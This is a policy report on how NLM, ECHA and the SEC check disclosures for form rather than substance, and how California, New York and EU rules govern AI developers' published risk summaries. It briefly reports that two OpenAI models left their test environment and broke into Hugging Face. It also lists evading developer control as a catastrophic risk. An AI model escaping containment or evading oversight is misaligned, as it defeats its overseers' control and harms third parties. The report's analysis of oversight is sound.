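Much of this problem arose because the form had no separate field for deaths from all causes until the Final Rule. Sponsors might enter deaths as adverse events or outcomes, or leave them out. Vuković and Pranić found no explicit figure for deaths in 76 of their 258 registry records, but none of those 76 trials was registered after the Final Rule. Deaths were also the only item whose reporting improved over time. This is good evidence that a compulsory field makes records more complete, but it does not show that the figures are correct.

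### Faults that remain in posted records

Some records are also harder to use because they leave out analyses. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* covers 2,823 completed later-stage trials designed to show that one treatment was better than another. Half had posted results for each group but no p-value or estimate of the difference between treatments. A reader can often calculate a simple difference from the group results, but can't reproduce an analysis that adjusts for participants' age or earlier symptoms.

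Other faults affect researchers who analyse thousands of records by computer. Miron, Gonçalves and Musen (2020), in *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded all 302,091 public records in April 2019. The automated rules worked well for simple fields such as dates, whole numbers and yes-or-no answers, which all had the right format. But contact details, outcome measures and study designs were often missing or too vague.

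Almost half of the medical conditions in these records were not written in the standard terms NLM recommends. One sponsor might write "heart attack" and another "myocardial infarction", and a computer would need extra help to match the two. Drug names had no required vocabulary either. The rules on who could join a trial were free text, and about 39% of records did not follow the expected layout of headings and bullet points. These problems are mainly in the registration half of the record, but they make it harder to find all the results for a particular disease or drug.

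A human reviewer could reasonably pass most of these entries because a person can understand them, so checking that each record makes sense is not enough to make a database consistent. The PRS could make entries more consistent by requiring people to choose from a list of terms, as Miron and colleagues recommend. They also found that its automated messages were inconsistent. A missing entry for masking (who knows which treatment each participant is getting) produced only a "note", the mildest message, while a missing number of groups produced a "warning".

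Information entered in the wrong field causes similar problems. In a few anaesthesia trials, the sponsor put adverse events in the wrong place or confused serious events with non-serious ones. A doctor reading the whole record might notice the mistake, but software that collects only the serious events would miss some or count too many.

Recent audits, including *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19*, suggest that inconsistent reporting persists, but several rely on fairly old records. The anaesthesia audit covered articles published between 2009 and 2020, and the transfusion audit covered trials whose results were posted by May 2019. Neither is a good test of how NLM's review has worked since NLM changed its posting procedure in January 2020.

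### Does the review make results more accurate?

The review almost certainly corrects some errors. When a reviewer questions an impossible value, the sponsor has to recheck the entry and will usually replace it with a better one. Correcting a unit or scale can also make a misleading entry accurate without changing the number.

But a sponsor can also satisfy a reviewer without making the record more accurate. If the lumbrexin company sees that it has entered 200 people in one table and 204 in another, the easiest solution is to change one number to match the other. If it doesn't check its data first, it may change the correct one. The record would then pass review, and readers would no longer see the contradiction that could have alerted them to the error.

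The comparisons with FDA reviews and journal articles can't show how often either thing happens. They mostly used records that had already passed review, so they measure the differences that remained afterward. Researchers would need to compare first submissions with final versions to find out what the review changed.

Nobody appears to have published such a study, although the material has been available since 2020. The public archive of the National Library of Medicine (NLM) includes uncorrected first versions of records for newer covered trials, because sponsors cannot fix a record between NLM's review and the record's posting, as the University at Buffalo's *Research Roundtable* explains. Collecting the versions is not difficult, because the R package ctrdata, described in *Aggregating and analysing clinical trials data from multiple public registers*, can download earlier versions of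 ClinicalTrials.gov records for comparison.

Researchers already use the archive to study whether investigators changed their planned outcomes. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* examined 292 trials at German university medical centres. In 14% of them, the primary outcome had changed during the trial but the latest registry entry matched the article, so only the archive showed the change. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* likewise compared the earliest and latest versions of each record. Neither study examined how NLM's comments affected the results.

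A study of the review could begin with covered trials whose results failed their first review after January 2020. For each major comment, researchers would record whether the sponsor changed a number, changed a label, added an explanation or did nothing. This part would need only the archive, and would show how much of the review concerns the numbers themselves.

To learn whether the new entries were more accurate, the researchers would need to compare them with an outside reference, ideally the participants' data. FDA reviews could serve for the primary outcomes of approved drugs, but they contain too little about harms and secondary outcomes. The people checking the entries should not know which version each one came from, since they might expect the later version to be better.

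As an invented example, suppose 400 entries received a comment. Of these, 30 were wrong at first and right in the final version, 10 were right at first and wrong in the final version, and the other 360 were right both times or wrong both times. The number of correct entries would have risen by 20, raising accuracy by 5 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard method for before-and-after comparisons, uses only the 40 entries that switched between right and wrong. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

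Sponsors also find mistakes without NLM's help, so the researchers should look at entries in the same records that reviewers didn't comment on. If 2% of those also went from wrong to right, the review would not account for all of the improvement in the entries they did comment on.

Even this study would miss any extra care that sponsors take because they know someone will read what they file. If Merck, for example, checks its records before filing partly to avoid major comments, the first version in the archive will already be more accurate because of the review.

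### Does the review give records credibility they haven't earned?

A reader who finds a result on a US government website and learns that government staff reviewed it may assume the staff confirmed the numbers. The review could then make a wrong result more convincing. This risk is greatest for plausible errors that NLM can't detect, because nothing in the record would make a reader suspicious.

NLM tells readers that it does not endorse the studies it lists. According to *About the Results Database*, those who supply the data are responsible for its accuracy.

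But someone who downloads thousands of records for analysis may never open the page that contains the disclaimer. NLM also removes its most prominent notice when the review ends, and a reader could easily take that to mean someone has checked the figures against the trial data.

The number of readers who make this mistake is unknown. Researchers could test for it by showing people the same results with and without a statement that NLM had reviewed them, and asking how likely the numbers were to be correct.

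Vuković and Pranić recommend that journal editors and peer reviewers compare manuscripts with the registry, even though their own findings made them doubt the reliability of both. Their advice is still sensible if editors ask the authors about any differences rather than assume that the registry is right.

NLM could reduce the risk of misunderstanding by stating on every finished record that staff checked the results for completeness and consistency but did not compare them with the trial's data.

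## Have other regulators reviewed form without judging content?

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checks whether companies' safety files on chemicals are complete, and EU law forbids it to judge the data at that stage. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews what companies tell investors but does not judge whether their shares are a good investment. The European case is the stricter test of a form review, because the ban is set in law and German government scientists later examined the files that had passed.

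### The completeness check in EU chemicals law

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires companies to register any substance they make or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year. A company files a dossier of studies on the substance's properties, such as whether it damages genes or builds up in fish. Larger quantities require more studies. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) issues a registration number only if the dossier is complete, and the company cannot lawfully sell the substance in the EU without registration.

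Article 20(2) of REACH (reproduced at reachonline.eu) requires ECHA to confirm that the dossier contains every required element. In this check, ECHA may not assess "the quality or the adequacy of any data or justifications submitted". It normally has three weeks, or three months for dossiers submitted shortly before one of the law's original registration deadlines. If anything is missing, ECHA tells the company what to add and sets a "reasonable deadline". It then checks the dossier again and accepts or rejects the registration. A company can appeal the decision to ECHA's independent Board of Appeal.

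At first, software did the whole check. It could detect whether the required fields contained text, but not whether the text meant anything (Fasey and Bolzonello, 2019, *Administrative Precedent and the Application of the REACH Regulation*). ECHA also gave companies a copy of the tool, so they could make sure a dossier would pass before filing it.

A dispute over charcoal showed the weakness of this method. On 16 July 2013 a company filed its own registration for charcoal, although other companies had already registered it jointly. ECHA accepted the dossier three days later. The lead company in the joint registration, which owned the rights to the relevant studies, appealed, arguing that the new dossier had no real content.

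ECHA admitted to its Board of Appeal that the dossier contained text that "clearly does not satisfy the information requirements". But it argued that it had no duty to look further, because the law barred it from assessing quality, and that automation was a practical necessity. In March 2016 the Board annulled the registration decision and ordered a new check. It held that confirming that the required elements are present does not mean assessing their quality, so the ban did not excuse ECHA from reading them.

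ECHA had already presented its plan for a manual check to companies in November 2015, four months before it lost the case (Sanchez Saez, 2015, *Updated completeness check*). The manual checks began in June 2016. By February 2017, according to the Food Packaging Forum, staff had checked 1,653 dossiers, a third of those received, and had asked companies to improve 329 of them (20%). ECHA also said it would recheck older dossiers and that companies would lose their registrations if they did not fill the gaps in time.

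### How close do the manual checks come to judging content?

ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024) lists six areas that staff now check by hand. These are the identity of the substance, reasons for omitting studies, proposals to test on vertebrates, the chemical safety report, reasons for filing data separately from other companies, and special requirements for very small particles (nanoforms). Some of these checks need no scientific judgement. For example, a company that writes "not available" in the field for the chemical's name has not completed it.

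Reasons for omitting studies are harder to review without judging their content. REACH lists the reasons it allows, and ECHA treats any other reason as incomplete. If a company said it left out a test in water because the test was too expensive, its dossier would fail, because cost is not on the list. If the company explained that the substance breaks down in water within seconds, and named the test method it had tried, the dossier would probably pass. Staff would not have to decide whether the explanation was true.

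Lawmakers have already decided which reasons for leaving out data are good enough, so ECHA staff only have to match the company's reason to a list. NLM's criteria have no such list for missing trial data, so ECHA's decisions should be easier to predict.

Even so, the boundary between form and content is not always clear. For some unusual descriptions of a substance's composition, ECHA requires a justification that is "scientifically fully substantiated". Staff probably cannot apply that standard without considering whether the justification is adequate. In June 2023, after rulings by the Board of Appeal, ECHA also stopped accepting one type of reason for omitting certain studies of aquatic toxicity and degradation. That change is easier to reconcile with the ban, because it concerns what the law allows every company to argue, not the strength of one company's evidence.

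Other checks compare parts of the dossier with one another. Under ECHA's *Revised completeness check to be launched in April 2020* (2019), the safety report on a hazardous substance must assess people's or the environment's exposure to it and include a matching exposure scenario for every use the company lists elsewhere in the dossier. NLM similarly compares participant numbers across tables.

The Board of Appeal has not decided how much technical detail the completeness check may examine. Fasey, a member of the Board, and Bolzonello, one of its legal advisers, suggest that the small number of appeals may leave room for deeper scrutiny. The number of appeals is weak evidence for this, because a company that wants to start selling may find it quicker to add the missing information than to appeal.

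Few dossiers ultimately fail ECHA's check. ECHA received 13,978 new and updated dossiers in 2025 and checked 31% of them by hand, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It requested 639 updates and issued 13,600 positive decisions and 151 negative ones, so about 1% of decisions were negative. By contrast, most results submissions fail NLM's first review. The rates are not directly comparable, because ECHA's total includes updates to dossiers it had already accepted, and companies can run the automated part of the check before they file.

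### How many complete dossiers are deficient?

ECHA uses a separate procedure, the compliance check, to judge whether the data in a dossier meet the law's requirements. If they do not, ECHA can order the company to supply more information, including new studies. If the company fails to respond, ECHA reports it to national authorities, which enforce the law.

Most dossiers never receive this check. The law originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of them, and the EU raised the target to 20% in 2019. Between 2009 and 2023, ECHA checked about 15,000 registrations, or 21% of full registrations, according to JD Supra. The share was around 30% for substances registered at 100 tonnes or more a year.

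When ECHA does look at the content, it often finds problems. In 2016 it carried out 183 new compliance checks and made 168 requests for more information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). But ECHA concentrates on dossiers it suspects have gaps, so this rate of about nine in ten may not hold for all dossiers.

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment screened chemical dossiers more broadly in two projects. Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015), in *REACH Compliance*, screened dossiers for chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest quantities and had to register by 2010. They used standard decision trees to compare each dossier with the legal requirements in eight areas, such as genetic toxicity, reproductive toxicity and harm to aquatic life. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, then screened dossiers for chemicals in the next-lower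 quantity band. They also examined 500 dossiers more closely to assess companies' reasons for omitting or replacing the standard studies.

| | Springer and colleagues | Oertel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity per year | 1,000 tonnes or more | 100 to 1,000 tonnes |
| Dossiers | 1,814 evaluated | 2,053 screened, 500 examined further |
| What the percentages describe | Whole dossiers | Average across the areas assessed |
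| Compliant | One dossier (0.1%) | 45% |
| Non-compliant | 58% | 24% |
| Undecided | 42% | 31% |

The second set of dossiers was not necessarily better, because Springer and colleagues classed a whole dossier as non-compliant if it failed in a single area, while Oertel and colleagues reported an average for individual areas. If each of eight areas had an independent 10% chance of failing, 57% of dossiers would fail in at least one. According to the German Environment Agency, which commissioned the work, 27% of the dossiers in the first project failed two or more requirements.

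In the undecided cases, companies had often replaced a standard study with data on a similar substance, or given a reason for omitting it, and reviewers could not tell from the first screening whether this was acceptable. The true failure rate in both projects could therefore be higher than the table shows. To check their method, Springer and colleagues compared their findings on human health with ECHA's compliance decisions for 31 substances, and the two largely agreed.

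A completeness check could not have caught many of the faults. Companies had tested a material that did not match the registered substance, for example, or had not followed an accepted test guideline. A reviewer who could not assess quality would have to let most of these studies pass.

But some of the faults were simple gaps. Genetic toxicity had the highest failure rate, at 28%, largely because companies had omitted studies without justifying the omission. In 15% of dossiers, the company had not assessed environmental exposure to a substance classified as hazardous. Staff could have noticed both problems without judging any science, and ECHA's manual checks now cover both. The 58% therefore resulted partly from poor software and partly from the legal limit on the check.

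All the dossiers in the first project came from the years when software did the whole check. Oertel and colleagues finished in 2018, only two years after manual checks began, so neither project is a good test of the current system. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* reports that ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers from 2021 to 2025 and issued 1,198 decisions requesting 6,693 pieces of information, or between five and six per decision. Dividing the decisions by the dossiers would not give a reliable failure rate, because one check can cover many companies' registrations of the same substance. EU Transition Pathways' summary of ECHA's report says that dossiers have improved but many substances still await full evaluation.

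The European Commission considered giving ECHA more power over dossiers the agency had already accepted. According to the consultancy H2Compliance, a draft revision of REACH would have let the agency check completeness at any time and revoke a registration that failed. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the Commission abandoned the revision in April 2026.

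### The SEC's review of company filings

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must publish filings that contain their accounts and describe their business and its risks. The Division of Corporation Finance at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews some of these filings. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), the Division must review every reporting company at least once every three years, but it does not disclose how it chooses what to review beyond that. Staff may read a whole filing, only the financial statements and related discussion, or only the disclosure on a particular issue.

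The Division does not evaluate the merits of a transaction or decide whether an investment is suitable for anyone. It also does not guarantee that a filing is complete and accurate, which remains the company's responsibility. NLM gives readers a similar warning about trial results.

If staff find a problem, they send the company a comment letter. Suppose a battery maker reports that it has "a broad customer base", but its accounts suggest that one carmaker buys 60% of its batteries. Staff could ask for the sales figures and tell the company to describe its dependence on that customer, but they would not say whether the shares were overpriced.

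The company normally answers by letter and amends the filing if necessary. An explanation often resolves the comment without any change, and staff can also accept a promise to improve the next filing. If the company disagrees, it can ask the head of the office that conducted the review to reconsider, or go to the Division's director. NLM's regulations provide no comparable appeal.

The SEC's review goes further into content than NLM's or ECHA's completeness check. Staff examine whether a company has followed accounting standards, which can require difficult judgements, such as whether to count a sale this year or next. They can also ask for information that is not in the filing. The SEC leaves the investment decision to investors but questions the figures and explanations they rely on.

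A company generally has to resolve SEC staff's comments before it can offer new securities. Its annual report, by contrast, is already public when staff review it. If an offering document is especially poor, staff may postpone the review until the company amends it. The SEC said in *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018) that it planned to publish the letters it sends in those cases.

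The SEC has published its comment letters and companies' replies since May 2005, at least 20 business days after finishing each review. Readers can see what staff questioned, how the company defended itself and what it agreed to change. However, each letter applies only to the filing in question and does not set general rules.

Researchers have used the published letters to study whether the reviews improve disclosure. In *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting*, Johnston and Petacchi (2017) examined share trading and found signs that investors' knowledge of a company became less unequal after a review. This evidence is indirect, because trading reflects much more than the quality of a filing.

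Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, studied companies that had received no comment letter. These companies changed their descriptions of business risks more if the SEC had commented on the risk descriptions of an industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. The study suggests that a review can influence far more companies than it covers, although the changes are not always improvements.

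### How the three reviews compare

| | NLM | ECHA's completeness check | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what counts as complete? | Regulations list the required data, and NLM's staff apply their own detailed criteria | REACH lists the required elements, ECHA's staff apply the list, and the Board of Appeal can overrule them | SEC rules and accounting standards set the requirements, and senior staff can reconsider a comment |
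| Does publication wait for the review? | Not for newer trials that the law covers, but it does for most others that fail | Yes, and so does permission to sell the substance | Not for annual reports, but securities offerings generally wait |
| Are comments public? | Short comments are public on newer covered trials that NLM posts before they pass | Article 20 does not require ECHA to publish its requests | Yes, together with the company's replies, after the review |
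| Does a second body judge substance? | The FDA does for products that need its approval, but nobody does for many other trials | ECHA does so itself, in a separate check of a minority of dossiers | No agency judges the investment, but independent auditors examine the annual accounts |

The charcoal case shows how little passing a form review can prove, since ECHA accepted any text and companies could test their dossiers in advance. The Board of Appeal required ECHA only to make sure that the text answered the question. NLM has avoided this problem by using human reviewers from the start.

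It also matters who can challenge the reviewer. A company whose dossier passes has no reason to complain that the check was too easy. The flaw in ECHA's check reached the Board of Appeal because a competitor had paid for real data and had a financial interest in exposing an empty dossier. A doctor who thinks NLM should not have passed a trial record has no similar right of appeal.

Whether publication should wait depends on whom the delay would hurt. When ECHA holds back a registration, the company loses sales and has a strong reason to complete its dossier. Holding back trial results mainly hurts doctors and patients, so the threat of delay works much better for ECHA than for NLM.

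By publishing its comment letters, the SEC lets companies learn from one another's mistakes and lets outsiders see whether staff asked sensible questions. But the letters appear only after the review, too late to warn anyone who bought shares before then. NLM's comments on newer trials appear beside the faulty results, so they are more useful as a warning, but they do not include a formal reply.

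The German screening is the strongest evidence that a complete file can still be poor. It also shows how standard reporting can help people judge the substance. Because companies had filed their studies under the same headings, the German team could examine 1,932 dossiers by hand in five months, according to ECHA (2015). It could also identify which requirements companies most often failed to meet. But the team needed access to the full data, and it still could not reach a firm conclusion on 42% of the dossiers it evaluated.

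## What must AI developers publish about risk assessments, and who checks it?

California law requires the largest AI developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a powerful new model. New York will have almost the same rule from 1 January 2027. Neither state requires an official to check the summary the way NLM checks trial results. In the European Union, a regulator receives a much fuller report and can demand more information, but the public may see only a shortened version, or nothing.

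### What is an AI risk summary?

Before a company releases an AI model, it can test whether the model might contribute to a disaster, for example by giving useful help to someone making a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems without human direction, or evading its developer's control. An AI risk summary is the company's published account of these assessments. It can be part of a system card or model card, a longer document that describes the model as a whole.

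Suppose an invented company, Pellam, is about to release a model called Corvid. Pellam gives Corvid 50 difficult questions about laboratory biology. Corvid answers 31 correctly, while human experts average 28. Under Pellam's own rules, a score above the experts' average is a warning sign, so the company adds a filter to block dangerous answers. Testers then try 200 times to get round the filter and succeed four times. Pellam decides that the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

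Most of this could go in a table, like the results of a trial, but the decision to release Corvid is a judgement about whether the evidence is good enough. Sponsors cannot put that kind of judgement in a trial record, but it is often what readers of a risk summary most want to know.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). It covers "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, have to summarise their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. If Pellam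 were a start-up, it could release Corvid without describing its biology tests.

The assessments concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

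- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out many possible harms. If a model gave thousands of people bad medical advice in separate conversations, the harm would not count because it would not come from a single incident. The law also excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, so Pellam would not have to count Corvid's ability to repeat information from a textbook.

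A large developer must publish its summary before or when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the summary must cover the assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the developer took under its "frontier AI framework".

The framework is a separate public document in which the company explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the thresholds it uses. It works somewhat like a trial's registration, because readers can compare what the company planned with what it reports. The company must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. But each company writes its own framework, so two companies could test similar models in very different ways and both comply.

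SB 53 also sets no minimum level of detail. Pellam could publish all the figures above, including the filter's four failures. Or it could write, "We assessed biological risk, found that Corvid crossed our warning threshold, and added safeguards that make the risk acceptable." Both versions summarise the assessment and its result, but readers could check very little in the second. An analysis from the California State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

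Companies can remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. This exception is reasonable, since a full list of Corvid's correct answers might help someone make a weapon. But Pellam could remove an embarrassing figure and call it a trade secret, and no official has to compare the published version with the original.

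Companies often use a model themselves before they release it. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for making a prohibited statement, failing to publish a compliant document or breaking its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The ban on false statements also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

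For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of that total. The maximum fine for a trial sponsor grows every day and, at the Bennett Institute's rate, would pass $1 million after 87 days. SB 53 does not specify whether each day without a required summary counts as a new violation.

### How New York's law differs

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments, which bring the law closer to California's, on 27 March 2026.

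The amended text, available from the New York State Senate, copies most of SB 53's publication rules, including the required summaries, their timing, the permitted redactions and the exception for good-faith statements. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

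The main difference is that New York creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers will send this office their confidential summaries about internal use every three months, unless it agrees to a different schedule. The office can share these summaries with other government bodies. Developers will pay its running costs.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office every two years, giving their owners, addresses and contacts. They cannot lawfully develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without one. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day until it corrects false information in the statement. New York has no equivalent way to make developers correct their risk summaries.

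### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models and requires providers of the most advanced ones to also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights as systemic risks. This is broader than the American definition, because a model could manipulate people or violate their rights without causing a single disaster.

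A code of practice describes how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and companies that don't sign can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety and security chapter, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires signatories to write a Model Report before they put a model on the market. They send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

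A Model Report requires much more of a company than an American summary does. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must explain how it ran and scored each relevant test and, where applicable, how the model compared with humans. It must also provide at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each of these tests, along with any available reports from outside evaluators.

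If Pellam had marked some of Corvid's wrong answers as correct, the AI Office might notice this in the examples. Five examples from a 50-question test would often include none of these answers, but the office can ask for more. NLM's reviewers cannot check trial results this way.

The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days. It must still send, without delay, an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any information about material changes to systemic risk. If Pellam released Corvid on Monday 1 March 2027, the full report could arrive as late as 22 March, after three weeks of public use.

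Companies must update the report if something materially undermines their justification, for instance if a serious incident occurs or the model gains new tools. They must generally also send a new version every six months for their most capable models. Only national security laws allow them to withhold parts of the report from the AI Office.

The public gets much less, because signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but the company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective if published. It does not have to publish a summary if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. European readers may still benefit from the American rules, because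 anyone can read a summary that Pellam puts on its website for California.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can also fine a company up to this amount for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

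### Does any office have to check the summaries?

None of the three sets of rules creates a routine review of published summaries for completeness or clarity.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office that receives risk information | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Must it review the public summary? | No | No | The code does not require it to |
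| Can it ask for corrections? | There is no set procedure | There is no set procedure, but the office can make rules | Yes, by requesting information or ordering a company to act |
| Can it delay publication? | No | No | The code gives it no such power, but the Commission can restrict the model itself |

California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone. It does not require the office to review the public summaries or the confidential ones about internal use. New York's law makes the same distinction.

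Either state's Attorney General could sue over a summary that omits something required, because failing to publish a "compliant document" is a violation. But a lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to fix a missing test description, and neither law provides for anything like an NLM comment and its 25-day deadline. New York's new office might be able to add such a step, since it can make rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements.

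Employees may be a more effective check on accuracy than officials who have only the summary. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that they have reasonable cause to believe their company has broken the law. Someone who ran Corvid's biology test would know if Pellam had changed the score from 31 to 21, but an outside reader would find both numbers plausible.

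The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers. It can request documents, evaluate a model and order a company to take corrective measures, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anyone can complain to the office about a suspected violation within its remit. Whistleblowers and businesses that build on a company's model have separate channels.

The AI Office can use these powers to review a report's substance, because it can test the model itself and disagree with the company's assessment. But the code's section on Model Reports does not set a deadline for the office to read them or require its approval before release. A company could therefore receive detailed questions about its report or hear nothing.

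### What have these offices done so far?

The AI Office has been the most visibly active of the three. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the companies' duties began. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler notes that the "simple request for information" was not as simple as the name suggests. A request is an early step and does not mean that the office has found a violation.

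On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", but he did not announce a recall. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes the reply as the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

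Staffing may limit how many reports the AI Office can examine closely. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began. The entire ClinicalTrials.gov team had 26 positions in 2013, and far more companies run clinical trials than make advanced AI models. But testing a model takes much more work than checking whether a table of trial results makes sense.

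The summaries that California's Office of Emergency Services receives are confidential, so it is harder to tell what the office has done with them. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual anonymised report on the safety incidents it has reviewed. The law does not require this report to cover risk summaries, so the report may not show how many companies sent them or whether anyone read them.

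New York's office cannot yet enforce the amended law. The law firm Davis Polk called the office "as-yet-unnamed" in an account of the act. The office's first annual report is due from January 2028 and can include recommended changes to the law and any other information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

### Could federal law replace the state laws?

Congress could override the state laws, and members of both chambers have drafted bills to do so. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed blocking state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

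A Senate draft in September would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress passed something similar, public summaries might matter less because officials could stop a release directly. Their value to outside researchers would depend on whether the law also required publication.

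Neither draft changes state law unless Congress enacts it. SB 53 recognises that federal law can override it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, but also identifies an emerging consensus around publishing safety frameworks.

More states are adopting similar rules. Illinois enacted a frontier AI law in mid-2026 that resembles California's and New York's but adds more requirements, according to KPMG (2026). In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which could make the state rules a national standard in practice.

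### What do published summaries contain and omit?

The California and New York laws contain nearly identical legislative findings that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks, but that not all of them voluntarily provided consistent and sufficient information. These findings explain why lawmakers acted, but they do not show how common the gaps were, because they name no companies and give no figures.

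*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from leading AI companies' public documents that are relevant to the safety and security measures in the third draft of the EU code. This helps show which measures companies were already addressing voluntarily.

A relevant passage is weak evidence that a summary is complete, though. If Pellam wrote only that "external experts tested Corvid", the sentence would be relevant to a measure on outside evaluation, but readers would not know who the experts were or what they found. The comparison also dates from July 2025, before either SB 53 or the EU duties applied. The EU later reorganised the chapter, which went from 16 commitments in the third draft to ten in the final version. The study is therefore useful evidence of voluntary practice, but it cannot show how well companies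 now comply.

It can also be hard to tell whether a summary is missing or late. A trial's results are due one year after a date that readers can look up, but a risk summary is due when a company "deploys" a model. Under SB 53, deployment does not include giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. If Pellam offered Corvid to 1,000 customers as a "research preview", critics might say Pellam had deployed the model, while Pellam called it a test.

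Updates raise a similar problem. A new version needs a summary only if it is "substantially modified", and the company describes in its own framework how it decides this. Pellam could release a series of small updates, none of which it considered substantial, until Corvid was much more capable than the version Pellam had assessed.

One public complaint about late information concerned an incident rather than a risk summary. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

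The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. Benifei's complaint shows how much regulators can depend on what a company chooses to announce. It does not establish that OpenAI missed the deadline, since a company could publish a blog post and still report on time.

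## Could a regulator check an AI risk summary for form alone?

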